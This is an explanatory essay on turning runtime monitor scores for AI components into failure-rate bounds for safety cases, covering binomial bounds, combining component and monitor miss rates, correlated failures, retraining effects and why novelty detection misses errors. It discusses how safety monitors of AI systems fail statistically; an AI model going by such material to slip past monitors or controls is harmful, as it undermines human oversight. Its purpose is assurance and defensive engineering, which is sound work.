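# Can Runtime Monitor Scores Be Converted into Defensible Failure-Rate Bounds?

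## What are monitor scores and failure-rate bounds?

A runtime monitor is a program that runs alongside an AI component in use and scores or flags the component's inputs, internal states or outputs. Engineers add monitors because testing before release cannot cover everything that a camera on a public road or a widely used chatbot will encounter. Each score applies to a single case, such as one image, answer or request.

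A safety argument, called a safety case or assurance case in some industries, sets out evidence, in a structured and auditable form, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its central claim is often a failure-rate bound, which is an upper limit on how often the system will fail, given with a confidence level and the conditions under which the limit holds. For example, a developer might claim "fewer than one failure per 1,000 demands, with 95% confidence, on motorways in daylight." Monitors continuously produce safety-related scores at little cost, while the evidence for a bound is expensive, so developers have an interest in deriving bounds from monitor scores.

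### Confidence, novelty and suspected harm

A confidence score is a number meant to indicate how likely the component's output is to be right. The easiest one to obtain comes from the network itself. In most classifiers, a final step called softmax converts the raw outputs into positive numbers that sum to one. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) warn developers against the temptation to read the largest of these numbers as a probability, because softmax only normalises the outputs and often yields overconfident predictions.

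Breast screening provides an example of a confidence monitor. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), describes a Dutch study of 41,469 past mammography exams. For each exam, a model produced a probability of malignancy and a measure of how certain that probability was. The researchers chose thresholds on half of the data and tested them on the other half. The model counted as certain in 38% of exams, and its reading alone would have decided whether to recall those women. Two radiologists would have read the rest. The cancer detection rate was nearly the same as with standard double reading (6.6 per 1,000 exams, against 6.7). However, the model confidently cleared one exam with a cancer that the original screening had caught.

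A novelty score measures how unlike the training or test data an input is, and detectors that use one are called out-of-distribution detectors. Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025), in *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, describe a simple design by Henzinger and colleagues. During training, the developers record the range of values that each neuron in a hidden layer takes. These ranges form a multidimensional box, and in operation the monitor flags any input whose activations fall outside it. Other detectors give a graded score. *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026), for example, applies the Mahalanobis distance to tissue images. This method models the network's internal features for each known class as a normal distribution and measures how far a new input is from the nearest class's mean, adjusting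 for the features' spread and correlations. Neither method uses the correct answer for the new input.

Scores for suspected harm are common in language model monitoring. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) build one from Llama Guard, a language model that classifies conversations as safe or unsafe. After each turn, they feed it the conversation so far and take the probability it assigns to the word "safe". The monitor raises an alarm the first time this probability drops below a fixed threshold.

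Every monitor with a threshold makes two kinds of error. The miss rate is the share of failures it does not flag, and the false alarm rate is the share of acceptable cases it flags. In the Llama Guard design, a higher threshold lowers the miss rate and raises the false alarm rate. Neither rate measures how common failures are, because the miss rate is calculated only among failures and the false alarm rate only among acceptable cases.

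### After a flag

How the system responds to a flag matters as much as the flag itself. It usually switches to something simpler, calls in a person, or stops. For vehicles and robots, Ferreira and colleagues describe switching to a simple controller that doesn't use the suspect component, though such a controller is hard to design when only machine learning can interpret the camera image. In that case, designers tend to return control to a human driver, which is hazardous when a fast reaction is needed, or trigger emergency braking, which may be dangerous on a highway.

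Chatbots have gentler versions of the same options. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that the company runs classifiers on every request to its Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 models. A request that looks like offensive hacking may go to a less capable model instead. The company blocks outright any attempt to extract the model's internal reasoning. If a user has turned off automatic switching, a request that would have been rerouted pauses the conversation. The safety of a flagged case therefore depends on what handles it next, and any accident during the fallback still counts as an accident.

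### The parts of a failure-rate bound

A bound has five parts, and a claim that leaves one out cannot be checked.

The first is the failure itself, an output that is wrong in a way that matters for safety. Ferreira and colleagues contrast a vision system that misses a pedestrian crossing the road with one that mistakes a tree for a street lamp. Both are errors, but the second may not change what the vehicle does. When a person or a second model judges the outputs, the scoring rule determines which ones count as failures. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a judge who also flags borderline answers produces a higher harm rate for the same model.

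A demand is one occasion on which the system must act correctly, and analysts count failures per demand. A disclosure that Kaur examines shows why the choice of demand matters. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 held-out prompts drew a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. If each prompt counts as one demand, the failure rate is between 0.33% and 3.09% at 95% confidence. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses. The failure rate per response, which matters to users because they receive responses, therefore cannot be calculated from the card.

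The third part is the population of demands. Reliability engineers describe it by an operational profile, which gives the probability of each kind of input in use. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) defines a network's error rate as the sum of the profile's probabilities over all the inputs that the network gets wrong. It equates this rate with the "probability of failure on demand" in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. A failure rate therefore depends on the operational profile as well as the component. Suppose a pedestrian detector fails on 1 demand in 100 in heavy rain and on 1 in 10,000 otherwise. In a town where 5% of demands come in heavy rain, its overall failure rate is about 6 in 10,000. In a town where 30% do, the same detector's rate is about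 31 in 10,000. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) accounts for this by splitting the operating scope into situations such as rain at night, estimating a failure probability within each, and weighting the estimates by how often each situation occurs.

A failure-rate bound also needs a limit and a confidence level. Bensalem and colleagues write such guarantees as P(error ≤ ε) > 1 − δ, where ε is the limit on the failure rate and δ is the maximum chance that the limit is wrong.

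### Failure probability and confidence

Readers easily confuse ε with δ. In "below 0.001 with 95% confidence", the 95% describes the method of calculation, not how often the system works. If testers repeated the whole trial many times with fresh cases and computed a limit each time, at least 95% of those limits would lie above the true failure rate. The rest would be too low, and testers could not tell this from the data of the trials that produced them. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a statistical certification scheme for AI, holds that regulators and legal frameworks must explicitly accommodate the remaining chance that the true rate exceeds the certified one.

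More data reduce only the statistical part of the uncertainty. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) works through a safety argument for a component that detects cones. One claim in the argument rests on a test in which the component detected 2,334 cones and missed 106, a detection rate of 95.66%. Because the test had so many cases, the method's formula assigns the claim an uncertainty of only 0.0008. The analysts then add uncertainty by hand, because a large number of cases is no evidence that the dataset was good.

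### The binomial upper bound

The Clopper-Pearson bound is the standard way to calculate an upper limit on a failure rate from test counts. Suppose that testers run n independent demands, each with the same unknown failure probability p, and observe k failures. The number of failures follows a binomial distribution. For each candidate value of p, the analyst computes the probability of observing k or fewer failures, which falls as p rises. The one-sided upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of p at which this probability has dropped to 5%. The bound is one-sided because a safety argument requires only an upper limit.

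The cone detector failed on 106 of 2,440 demands, an observed rate of 4.3%. If the demands were independent, an upper bound on its failure rate is about 5.1%.

With no failures at all the algebra becomes very short. The probability of n clean demands in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the upper bound

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

and since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the bound is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons for any series of more than 30 operations with no complication of a given kind, so that they would not mistake a record of zero for a risk of zero.

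If a system handles n = 3,000 demands without a failure, the exact formula gives a 95% upper bound of 0.000998 on its failure rate, and the rule of three gives 0.001, or one failure in 1,000 demands. A system that fails once in 500 demands on average would pass this test only 0.2% of the time, and one that fails once in 1,000 would pass 5% of the time. One that fails once in 2,000 would pass 22% of the time, which is too often for a pass to rule it out, so the test can't support a bound that tight. A single failure among the 3,000 demands would raise the bound to about 0.0016. Requiring 99% confidence would raise it to about 0.0015, even with no failures.

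Lowering the limit tenfold takes about ten times as many clean trials. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lists 29, 299 and 2,995 clean trials for limits of 0.10, 0.01 and 0.001. This scaling makes very low failure rates hard to demonstrate by testing. The limit also depends on the formula used. *Bounding the Black Box* uses Hoeffding's inequality, a more general bound that the paper itself calls notoriously conservative. For 3,000 clean trials, it gives a limit of about 2.2%, roughly twenty times the binomial limit.

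All of this depends on the tests being independent. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing control policies trained by trial and error, ensures this by drawing a new starting state and new noise for every test episode. Few real datasets are collected that way. Three thousand consecutive frames from one drive do not count as 3,000 independent demands, because a detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame will probably miss the same pedestrian in the next. For language models, Kaur likewise counts a hundred probes from one expert as a single trial when each probe depends on the previous answer.

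### Calibration, exchangeability and shift

Three further terms describe how scores and test data relate to the cases that come later.

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, when it gives 90% confidence, it should be right about 90% of the time. "Calibration" can also mean setting a threshold on labelled data, as the mammography researchers did with the first half of their exams. Even if a monitor's threshold is set carefully, its scores may not be usable as probabilities.

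Exchangeability is the assumption that reordering the labelled calibration cases and the future case would not change their joint probability. It is a weaker assumption than independence. For example, cards drawn from a shuffled pack are exchangeable, even though each draw changes the odds for the next. Conformal methods generally rely on exchangeability, and Schirmer and colleagues assume it when they set their alarm threshold. It fails if the calibration cases come from summer and the future ones from winter.

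Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which someone gathered the data and those in which the system operates. It comes in several kinds:

- **Covariate shift.** The inputs change while the right answer for any given input stays the same. Fog, darkness and failing sensors are the typical causes for a camera. Ferreira and colleagues set apart a "semantic" variety, in which familiar objects take on unfamiliar attributes, such as pedestrians in winter coats before a detector trained in summer.
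- **Novel classes.** An object belongs to no category that the model knows. If a dog crosses the road in front of a network with no category for dogs, none of its possible outputs is correct.
- **Label shift.** The mix of right answers changes. A screening programme might move to a population in which cancer is more common, though the tumours look the same as before.
- **Concept shift.** The right answer to the same input changes, for example when a company rewrites its rules on which requests are harmful.

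Any of these can invalidate a bound even if its arithmetic is correct. Kaur states the most general version of this point, which is that a test with no harmful outputs sets no upper limit on the rate of harmful outputs in deployment unless some further assumption links the two populations. The failures may all involve kinds of input that the test barely sampled but that users send constantly.

### Single cases and populations

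Developers usually judge a monitor's score by how well it ranks cases. The common measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen good one. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so replacing every score with its square root would not change it. Monitors for two components could both have an AUROC of 0.95 even if one component fails on 1 demand in 100 and the other on 1 in 100,000.

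Good ranking does not even guarantee useful alarms. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), which studies monitors for language-model agents, cites an earlier finding that a monitor called PrefixGuard ranked well across four sets of agent tasks but did not necessarily produce first alerts that anyone could act on when the false alarm rate had to be low.

Bensalem and colleagues distinguish claims about the current input from claims about all possible next inputs. A monitor's score is a claim about the current input, or can be used to make one. A failure-rate bound is a claim about all possible next inputs, and it requires information that no single score contains, namely a count of failures, a count of demands, and a reason to think that future demands will resemble those counted.

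## How do a component's failures and a monitor's misses combine into one rate?

A monitored system fails on a demand when the component makes an error and the monitor doesn't flag it. The system's failure rate therefore depends on how often the component makes errors, how often the monitor misses them, and how often the system operates in untested conditions.

Software can have a failure rate even though it gives the same output every time it receives the same input in the same state. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains that the randomness lies in the demands. Nobody can predict which demand will come next, so nobody can predict whether the program will get it wrong. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) relies on this idea to put an image detector into a fault tree, a diagram of how component faults combine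 to cause an accident. The detector's chance of missing an object in one image goes into the tree as a constant, like the failure probability of a physical part. The paper acknowledges that this analogy is limited, because in the worst case the detector fails consistently on a whole sequence of images.

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases*, give a way to combine the different rates. Their calculation uses four quantities:

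- p_out is the chance that a demand falls outside the operating scope.
- p_fail is the chance that the component fails on a demand inside the scope.
- d_fail is the share of those failures that the monitor flags, or one minus the miss rate.
- d_out is the share of out-of-scope demands that some check flags.

Take the demands inside the scope first. They make up a fraction 1 − p_out of all demands. The component fails on a fraction p_fail of them, and a fraction 1 − d_fail of those failures goes unflagged. Multiplying the three fractions gives the rate of unflagged failures inside the scope. Outside it, developers have no representative test data, so Kläs and colleagues assume the worst, which is that the component fails every time. Only the flagged cases are then safe, and the out-of-scope demands contribute p_out × (1 − d_out). Adding the two parts gives

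system failure rate ≤ (1 − p_out) × p_fail × (1 − d_fail) + p_out × (1 − d_out).

The last term sets a lower limit on the failure rate the developer can claim. Testing millions of in-scope images can drive the estimate of p_fail towards zero, but it doesn't change this term. If one demand in 2,000 falls outside the scope undetected, the developer can't claim a failure rate below one in 2,000. To lower the limit, the developer has to keep the system inside its scope, detect when it leaves, or widen the scope and test the new part.

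The formula also counts every flagged demand as safe, but the fallback can fail. Suppose the monitor flags 2% of demands, including false alarms, and the fallback causes an accident on one in 1,000 of them. That adds 0.00002 to the rate, which is 1% of a target of 0.002 but all of a target of 0.00002.

### The stop-sign example

Kläs and colleagues illustrate the method with a component that checks camera images for a stop sign at an intersection. The dangerous error is missing a sign. False detections don't count as failures, so all 100,000 test images contain a real stop sign. The target for public streets in Germany is at most 0.002 unflagged failures per image, with a confidence of 0.9999.

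If the car never left the scope and had no monitor, the component would meet the target if it missed fewer than 149 of the signs. But a car can leave the scope by driving into France, and Germany may redesign its stop signs, which would also put the car outside the scope. Kläs and colleagues suppose that p_out is estimated at 0.0005 from records of where the fleet has driven and how often signs have changed. This estimate rests partly on expert judgement, and it rises the longer the component stays in use. It accounts for a quarter of the target even if the component makes no errors inside its scope.

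The monitor offsets part of this. In the example, the component fails on about 200 of the test images and the monitor flags 85 of those failures, a rate of 0.425. With so few failures, however, the lower bound on d_fail at 0.9999 confidence is only 0.30.

A GPS check lowers the floor from 0.0005 to about 0.00025. Kläs and colleagues assume that half of the out-of-scope cases are cars abroad, and the check catches 99% of these, so d_out is 0.495. They would also install a learned novelty detector, but they leave it out of the calculation because nobody has a representative sample of out-of-scope inputs on which to measure its detection rate.

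The published equation mistakenly subtracts p_fail × d_fail without first multiplying by 1 − p_out, which slightly overstates the monitor's benefit. The difference here is 0.002 × 0.30 × 0.0005, or 3 in 10 million, and it changes none of the figures below.

The table gives the highest failure bound the test can produce with the system still meeting its target. The numbers of misses are calculated with the binomial formula and rounded to the nearest five.

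| What the calculation includes | Highest acceptable test bound | Misses allowed in 100,000 images | Same bound if 0.1% of labels are wrong | Misses allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test results only | 0.0020 | 150 | 0.0010 | 65 |
| Also use outside the scope | 0.0015 | 105 | 0.0005 | 25 |
| Also the failure monitor | 0.0021 | 160 | 0.0011 | 75 |
| Also the GPS check | 0.0025 | 190 | 0.0015 | 105 |

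The right-hand columns account for labelling errors. Kläs and colleagues suppose that one label in 1,000 is wrong, an error rate that would go unnoticed in most machine learning projects. To be cautious, they also suppose that each wrong label hides a real failure. Every limit then falls by 0.001, which is half of this safety target. For an unmonitored component that might leave its scope, the number of misses allowed drops from about 105 to about 25.

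Even this treatment of labels is somewhat generous, because adding the hidden failures to p_fail assumes that the monitor catches 30% of them, which nobody has checked. Kläs and colleagues observe that images which are hard to label are often the ones that the component gets wrong. The monitor may well perform worse on them too. If it caught none of the hidden failures, the limit in the bottom row would be about 0.0011 instead of 0.0015.

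### One count or two bounds

The 200 failures in the example are more than any row of the table allows. At 0.9999 confidence, 200 failures in 100,000 images give an upper bound of 0.00258 on p_fail. The monitor detected 85 of these failures, which gives a lower bound of 0.299 on d_fail. The rate of unflagged failures is then at most 0.00258 × (1 − 0.299), or 0.00181. Adding the floor of 0.00025 brings the total to 0.00206, so the system narrowly misses its target of 0.002.

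There is a more direct way to use the same data. The failures that matter are the 115 that the monitor did not flag. If the analyst treats "failed and not flagged" as a single outcome, the binomial upper bound for 115 such outcomes in 100,000 images is 0.00160. With the floor added, the total is 0.00186, and the system meets its target. (Labelling errors at the rate supposed above would push both totals over it.)

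The two-step calculation gives a higher figure because it assumes both the highest true failure rate and the lowest true detection rate that the data plausibly allow. The direct count has to allow for sampling error in only one estimate.

The two-step result also has a lower confidence level than it appears to. Each of its two bounds has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 2 in 10,000. To keep an overall confidence of 0.9999, the analyst must divide the permitted chance of error between the bounds, for example by calculating each at 0.99995. That raises the result from 0.00181 to about 0.00184. The change is small here, but the estimates of p_out, d_out and the labelling error rate can also be wrong, and each needs a share of the permitted chance of error.

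Developers usually use the two-step method when they have too few failures from the component itself. If a good component fails on only three test images, those are too few to estimate the monitor's detection rate reliably. A developer may want to measure that rate on failures from other sources, such as simulation, an earlier version of the component, or deliberately corrupted images. The calculation then depends on whether the monitor catches the component's own failures as often as it caught those from the other sources.

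### Why rates measured separately cannot be multiplied

Engineers have faced a version of this problem for decades in aircraft and nuclear plants, some of which use two programs, written separately to do the same job, in the hope that one will work when the other fails. If each program fails on one demand in 1,000, both will fail together on one in a million only if their failures are independent. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, note that repeated experiments have shown independence to be an unsafe assumption. Some demands are harder than others, whoever writes the program. When one program fails, the demand was probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely than usual to fail on it too.

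*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, by Littlewood and Miller, puts this into mathematics. For each possible demand, let θ_A be the chance that a program developed in one way fails on it, and θ_B the chance for a program developed in another way. The probability that both fail on a random demand is

P(both fail) = P_A × P_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B),

where P_A and P_B are the two average failure probabilities. The covariance is positive if the demands that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. It is zero if the two kinds of difficulty are unrelated, and only then does simple multiplication give the right answer.

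The same formula applies to a component and its monitor, with θ_B as the chance that the monitor would miss a failure on the given input. Suppose 99% of inputs are easy, and on these the component fails with probability 0.001 and the monitor would miss a failure with probability 0.01. On the other 1%, which are hard, these probabilities are 0.2 and 0.5. Assume failures and misses are independent within each group.

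On average, the component fails on 0.00299 of inputs and the monitor's chance of a miss is 0.0149. Multiplying these averages gives 0.000045. The true rate of unflagged failures is

0.99 × 0.001 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.00101,

which is about 23 times higher. Nearly all of it comes from the hard inputs, and the covariance accounts for 0.00097 of it.

The mistake is using 0.0149, which is an average over all inputs, when two-thirds of the component's failures fall on the hard 1%. The monitor misses about 34% of actual failures, and 0.00299 × 0.34 does give 0.00101. In the formula at the start of this section, d_fail therefore has to be 66%, the share of this component's own failures that the monitor catches, rather than 98.5%, which is averaged over all inputs.

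In *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, Popov and Strigini (2010) analyze a program paired with a checker. They observe that software engineers argue about the value of writing a program twice but accept checkers as obvious good practice, although the resulting systems are equally difficult to assess. They also describe an easy mistake, in which a tester divides the inputs into classes, measures the checker's detection rate in each class, and averages these rates according to how often each class occurs. This averaging produces the 98.5% figure. The remedy in the example is to multiply the program's failure rate by the checker's miss rate within each class before adding up. This works only to the extent that the inputs within a class are about equally hard, and any class that a tester defines can contain unnoticed hard cases.

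Popov and Strigini go further and argue that a checker's detection rate is defined only for a specified component, or range of possible components, whose failures it has to catch. This is a problem for fault injection, in which testers plant artificial faults in a program and count how many the checker detects. The method can work well for random hardware faults. For example, testers can test how a computer copes with cosmic rays by exposing it to stronger radiation of the same kind, and the faults will resemble the natural ones. But nobody knows what undiscovered design faults look like, so the detection rate on real ones could in principle be anything between 0 and 1, whatever the rate on planted ones. Popov and Strigini consider such extremes unlikely, but they ask for an argument about the probable size of the error, which they found published studies usually lacked. The same objection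 applies to testing an AI monitor with spoiled images or simulated failures.

*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* points out that the covariance can also be negative, in which case the pair fails less often than independence would predict. This would happen if the monitor were strongest where the component was weakest. The paper considers a negative value unlikely for pairs of programs, and a developer who wants to claim one needs data on the component and monitor working together.

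Physically separating a component and its monitor helps, but it doesn't prevent every shared failure. According to *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020), IEC 61508 requires "sufficient independence" between a machine learning component and its safety monitor, with an analysis of faults that could disable both. That analysis can find a shared power supply or a shared camera. But fog may make a camera and a laser scanner fail together even if they share no parts. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists sensors that find similar situations difficult among the weak points of monitored designs.

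### Monitors that might be perfect

Multiplication is legitimate for one kind of monitor. The idea grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which has two systems for shutting down the reactor. The main one runs about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that it had no faults. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that assessors might believe such a system to be perfect, meaning that it will never fail because of a design fault however long it runs. The assessors could express their uncertainty about this as a probability that the system is imperfect.

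Call the main system A, with failure probability p_A per demand, and the simple one B, with probability p_B of being imperfect. The argument then takes four steps:

1. If A works, or if B is perfect, the system as a whole does not fail.
2. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails whenever A does.
3. The system's failure probability is then at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
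4. B either has a fault or has none, whichever demand comes next. Learning that B is imperfect says nothing about whether the next demand is a hard one, so A's chance of failing on it is still p_A.

The bound is therefore p_A × p_B. The covariance term disappears because p_B is the probability that B contains a fault somewhere, not a rate of failure over demands. Learning that B contains a fault would not suggest that a particular demand is hard, whereas learning that B fails on that demand would. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two urns, one holding all the demands that might arise and the other holding all the programs that a comparable team might have written for B. The draw from one urn does not affect the draw from the other.

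This reasoning assumes that p_A and p_B are known, but assessors have to judge them, and their judgements may be linked. If A fails during testing, an assessor may suspect that the engineers misunderstood the requirements, which would cast doubt on B as well. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a probability C for causes that would defeat both systems. The bound becomes C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B. With C at 10⁻⁵, p_A at 10⁻³ and p_B at 10⁻², the result is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. In his slides *On the reliability of Monitored Systems*, Rushby uses a p_B of 10⁻³ and gets 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Making the backup ten times less likely to be imperfect cuts the bound by less than half, because C now accounts for most of it. The value of C comes from British nuclear practice, which recommends 10⁻⁵ as the lowest probability that anyone should claim for common causes.

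The argument also applies to a monitor that watches a working system and raises an alarm, with C replaced by a term for sensors and other mechanisms that the two share. But it lowers the bound only if the monitor might be perfect. Littlewood and Rushby have in mind a very small program that engineers have proved correct or generated automatically from a formal statement of a safety property. If a test reveals a single miss, the monitor is not perfect and must be replaced. The stop-sign monitor missed 115 of 200 failures, so it is certainly imperfect. That makes p_B equal to 1 and the bound equal to p_A, the same as with no monitor. This is true of any learned monitor with a known miss rate above zero, however small.

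A proof about the monitor's code is also not enough, because the monitor might check the wrong thing. Littlewood and Rushby describe American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, an Airbus A300 that went into a series of stalls. A monitor looked for faults in an electronic data link by checking whether the data were physically plausible, and its designers had ruled out roll rates above 40 degrees per second. The aircraft was rolling that fast, so the monitor registered a fault and triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' main instruments while they were trying to recover. The monitor had met its specification. How well a monitored property matches the danger varies from one demand to the next, so Littlewood and Rushby treat the match as a question of reliability, not perfection. This match is the main difficulty for AI components. An engineer could prove that a program correctly compares a confidence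 score with a threshold and still not know how often the component is confidently wrong.

Attempts to make monitors less prone to false alarms can create shared causes of failure. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 ran out of fuel over Europe, although there was plenty in the plane's other tanks. An independent device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer discarded its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably added this condition to avoid false alarms. On that flight, both fuel computers had faults but neither counted as failed, so the crew got no warning from the device.

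Zhao and colleagues relax the demand for perfection a little. They call a system "quasi-perfect" if its failure probability is below some very small number ε, chosen so that it would probably never fail in its working life. A reactor protection system that faces two demands a year for 50 years needs an ε of about 10⁻⁴ to have a 99% chance of this. The bound is then

ε × (1 − p_B) + p_A × p_B,

where p_B is now the probability that B falls short of quasi-perfection. In the first term, ε is not multiplied by p_A, because B's few failures might all come on demands where A fails too. With p_A at 10⁻³ and p_B at 10⁻², the bound is 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, and ε makes up most of it. A monitor therefore has to be far more reliable than the component for this approach to bring much benefit. Most monitors of AI components are nowhere near that, which leaves developers with the joint count.

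### When the component changes

A joint count applies to one version of the component, and developers retrain AI components often. If they could measure a monitor's detection rate once and reuse it, they would need only a new estimate of the component's failure rate after each retraining, which would save a great deal of testing. A safer component would also always make the system safer.

In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) tested this in a driving simulator. A neural network drove the car, and they saved five versions of the network, C1 to C5, at successive stages of training. The monitor, which stayed the same throughout, was a conventional program that used a laser scanner to track obstacles and braked if the car came too close to one. The network did not use the scanner, so the design followed the usual advice to give a monitor its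 own sensor.

Each controller drove 2,400 scenarios without the monitor, and each scenario ended when the car crashed or reached its destination. The researchers then replayed each run with the monitor on and let it brake during the last two seconds before a crash. They defined coverage as the share of the controller's crashes that the monitor prevented. This is stricter than a detection rate because an alarm that comes too late to stop the car does not count. The table compares the two controllers with the lowest crash rates, C2 and the more thoroughly trained C5, in crashes per kilometre.

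| Traffic | C2 alone | Coverage | C2 with monitor | C5 alone | Coverage | C5 with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 | 73% | 0.130 | 0.32 | 54% | 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 | 74% | 0.192 | 0.55 | 60% | 0.220 |

In all four kinds of traffic, controller C5 was safer than C2 without the monitor but less safe with it, though only slightly in default traffic. With twice the vehicles, C5 crashed 26% less often than C2 without the monitor and 18% more often with it. Terrosi and colleagues explain that training had taught the controller to handle many of the situations in which the monitor used to step in, and the crashes that remained were harder to prevent.

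A developer who measured coverage with C2 and reused it for C5 would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over the four kinds of traffic. The simulated rate was 0.174, so the prediction would have been 39% too low.

It is unclear how far these results carry over to real cars. The controllers crashed every few kilometres, which made crashes easy to count but is far more often than commercial vehicles crash. Further training did not always make the combined system less safe, since C5 with the monitor was safer than C4 with the monitor in every kind of traffic. The setup also favoured the monitor because its interventions could prevent crashes but never cause them, whereas hard braking on a real road can lead to a collision from behind. Terrosi and colleagues present the experiment as proof that the effect can occur and make no claim about how common it is. That is still reason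 enough not to assume, without evidence, that a monitor's coverage will stay the same after retraining. They recommend testing the component and monitor together after every change to the component, which they acknowledge is much more onerous than testing the two separately.

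## Does detecting unfamiliar inputs amount to predicting failures?

Novelty detectors appeal to developers because they can fit one with the training data they already have, without any examples of failure. The usual reasoning is that a network does well on inputs that resemble its training data and badly on others, so a detector that flags unfamiliar inputs should also flag most failures. If that were right, a developer could take the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector flags and use it as d_fail, the monitor's detection rate for failures, when calculating the system's failure rate.

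### Four kinds of case

A novelty detector misses most failures on familiar inputs and needlessly flags unfamiliar inputs that the system handles correctly. The usual argument that detecting unfamiliar inputs predicts failures leaves out both cases.

Suppose a component handles 1,000,000 inputs, 1% of them unfamiliar. It fails on 5% of the unfamiliar inputs and 0.2% of the familiar ones, so failure is 25 times as likely on an unfamiliar input. A novelty detector flags 95% of the unfamiliar inputs and 5% of the familiar ones. Within each group, the detector is equally likely to flag an input whether or not the component fails on it.

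| Input | Correct outputs | Of which flagged | Failures | Of which flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 988,020 | 49,401 | 1,980 | 99 |
| Unfamiliar | 9,500 | 9,025 | 500 | 475 |

The detector flags 95% of unfamiliar inputs but only 574 of the 2,480 failures, or 23%. Four-fifths of the failures happen on familiar inputs because there are 99 times as many of them. A perfect novelty detector would catch fewer failures, 500 or 20%, because 99 of the 574 were on familiar inputs flagged by mistake. Only about 1% of the 59,000 flags are on inputs that fail.

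If u is the share of failures that occur on unfamiliar inputs, this detector catches a fraction 0.95u + 0.05(1 − u) of all failures. Here u is 0.20, but it would have to be 0.94 for the detector to catch 90% of failures. A component that almost never failed on familiar inputs could have a u that high. If its failure rate on those inputs were 0.002% instead of 0.2%, u would be 0.96 and the same detector would catch 92% of failures. Because u depends on the component and on how often unfamiliar inputs turn up, it can't be measured by testing the novelty detector alone.

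### Tests against actual errors

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argued in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that researchers should judge monitors by the errors they catch rather than the unfamiliar inputs they detect, and measured how much difference this makes. They used networks trained on three collections of small images and paired each collection with nine sets of unfamiliar ones. Three of the nine sets showed things for which the network had no category, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated versions of familiar images, and three contained images subtly altered to fool the network. Testing two network designs on each pairing gave 54 scenarios.

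Guérin and colleagues used the known labels to simulate a perfect novelty detector. Even this detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most scenarios with new categories. It missed a larger share with altered images, where it also rejected many correct predictions.

The 7% figure makes novelty detection look more effective than it would be where new objects are rare. A network is always wrong about an object for which it has no category, so a test set full of such objects contains many errors that a novelty detector will catch. Suppose a network errs on 7.5% of familiar images. A perfect novelty detector would catch 93% of all errors if half of the test images showed new categories, but only 12% if 1% of them did.

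Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors, two based on the network's internal features and four on its outputs. They ran a statistical test on each pair across the 54 scenarios, once for separating familiar from unfamiliar images and once for catching errors. The box method of Henzinger and colleagues clearly caught the largest share of errors, but it had no clear lead at spotting unfamiliar images. A developer who chose a monitor by its score on a novelty benchmark could therefore miss the one that catches the most errors.

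The point at which inputs become "unfamiliar" is also hard to define. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of test photos in three steps, one network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. Nothing in the photos shows at which step they became unfamiliar, but it is much easier to tell whether the network got a labelled photo right.

More recent work found the same gap in object detection. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) tried to predict when a widely used detector would miss a person in a photo. On ordinary photos, three novelty methods had an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. A monitor trained on photos labelled by whether the detector had missed someone reached 0.93. The detector found 64% of the people in all the photos, 85% of those in the photos that the trained monitor accepted, and only about 65% of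 those in the photos that the novelty methods accepted.

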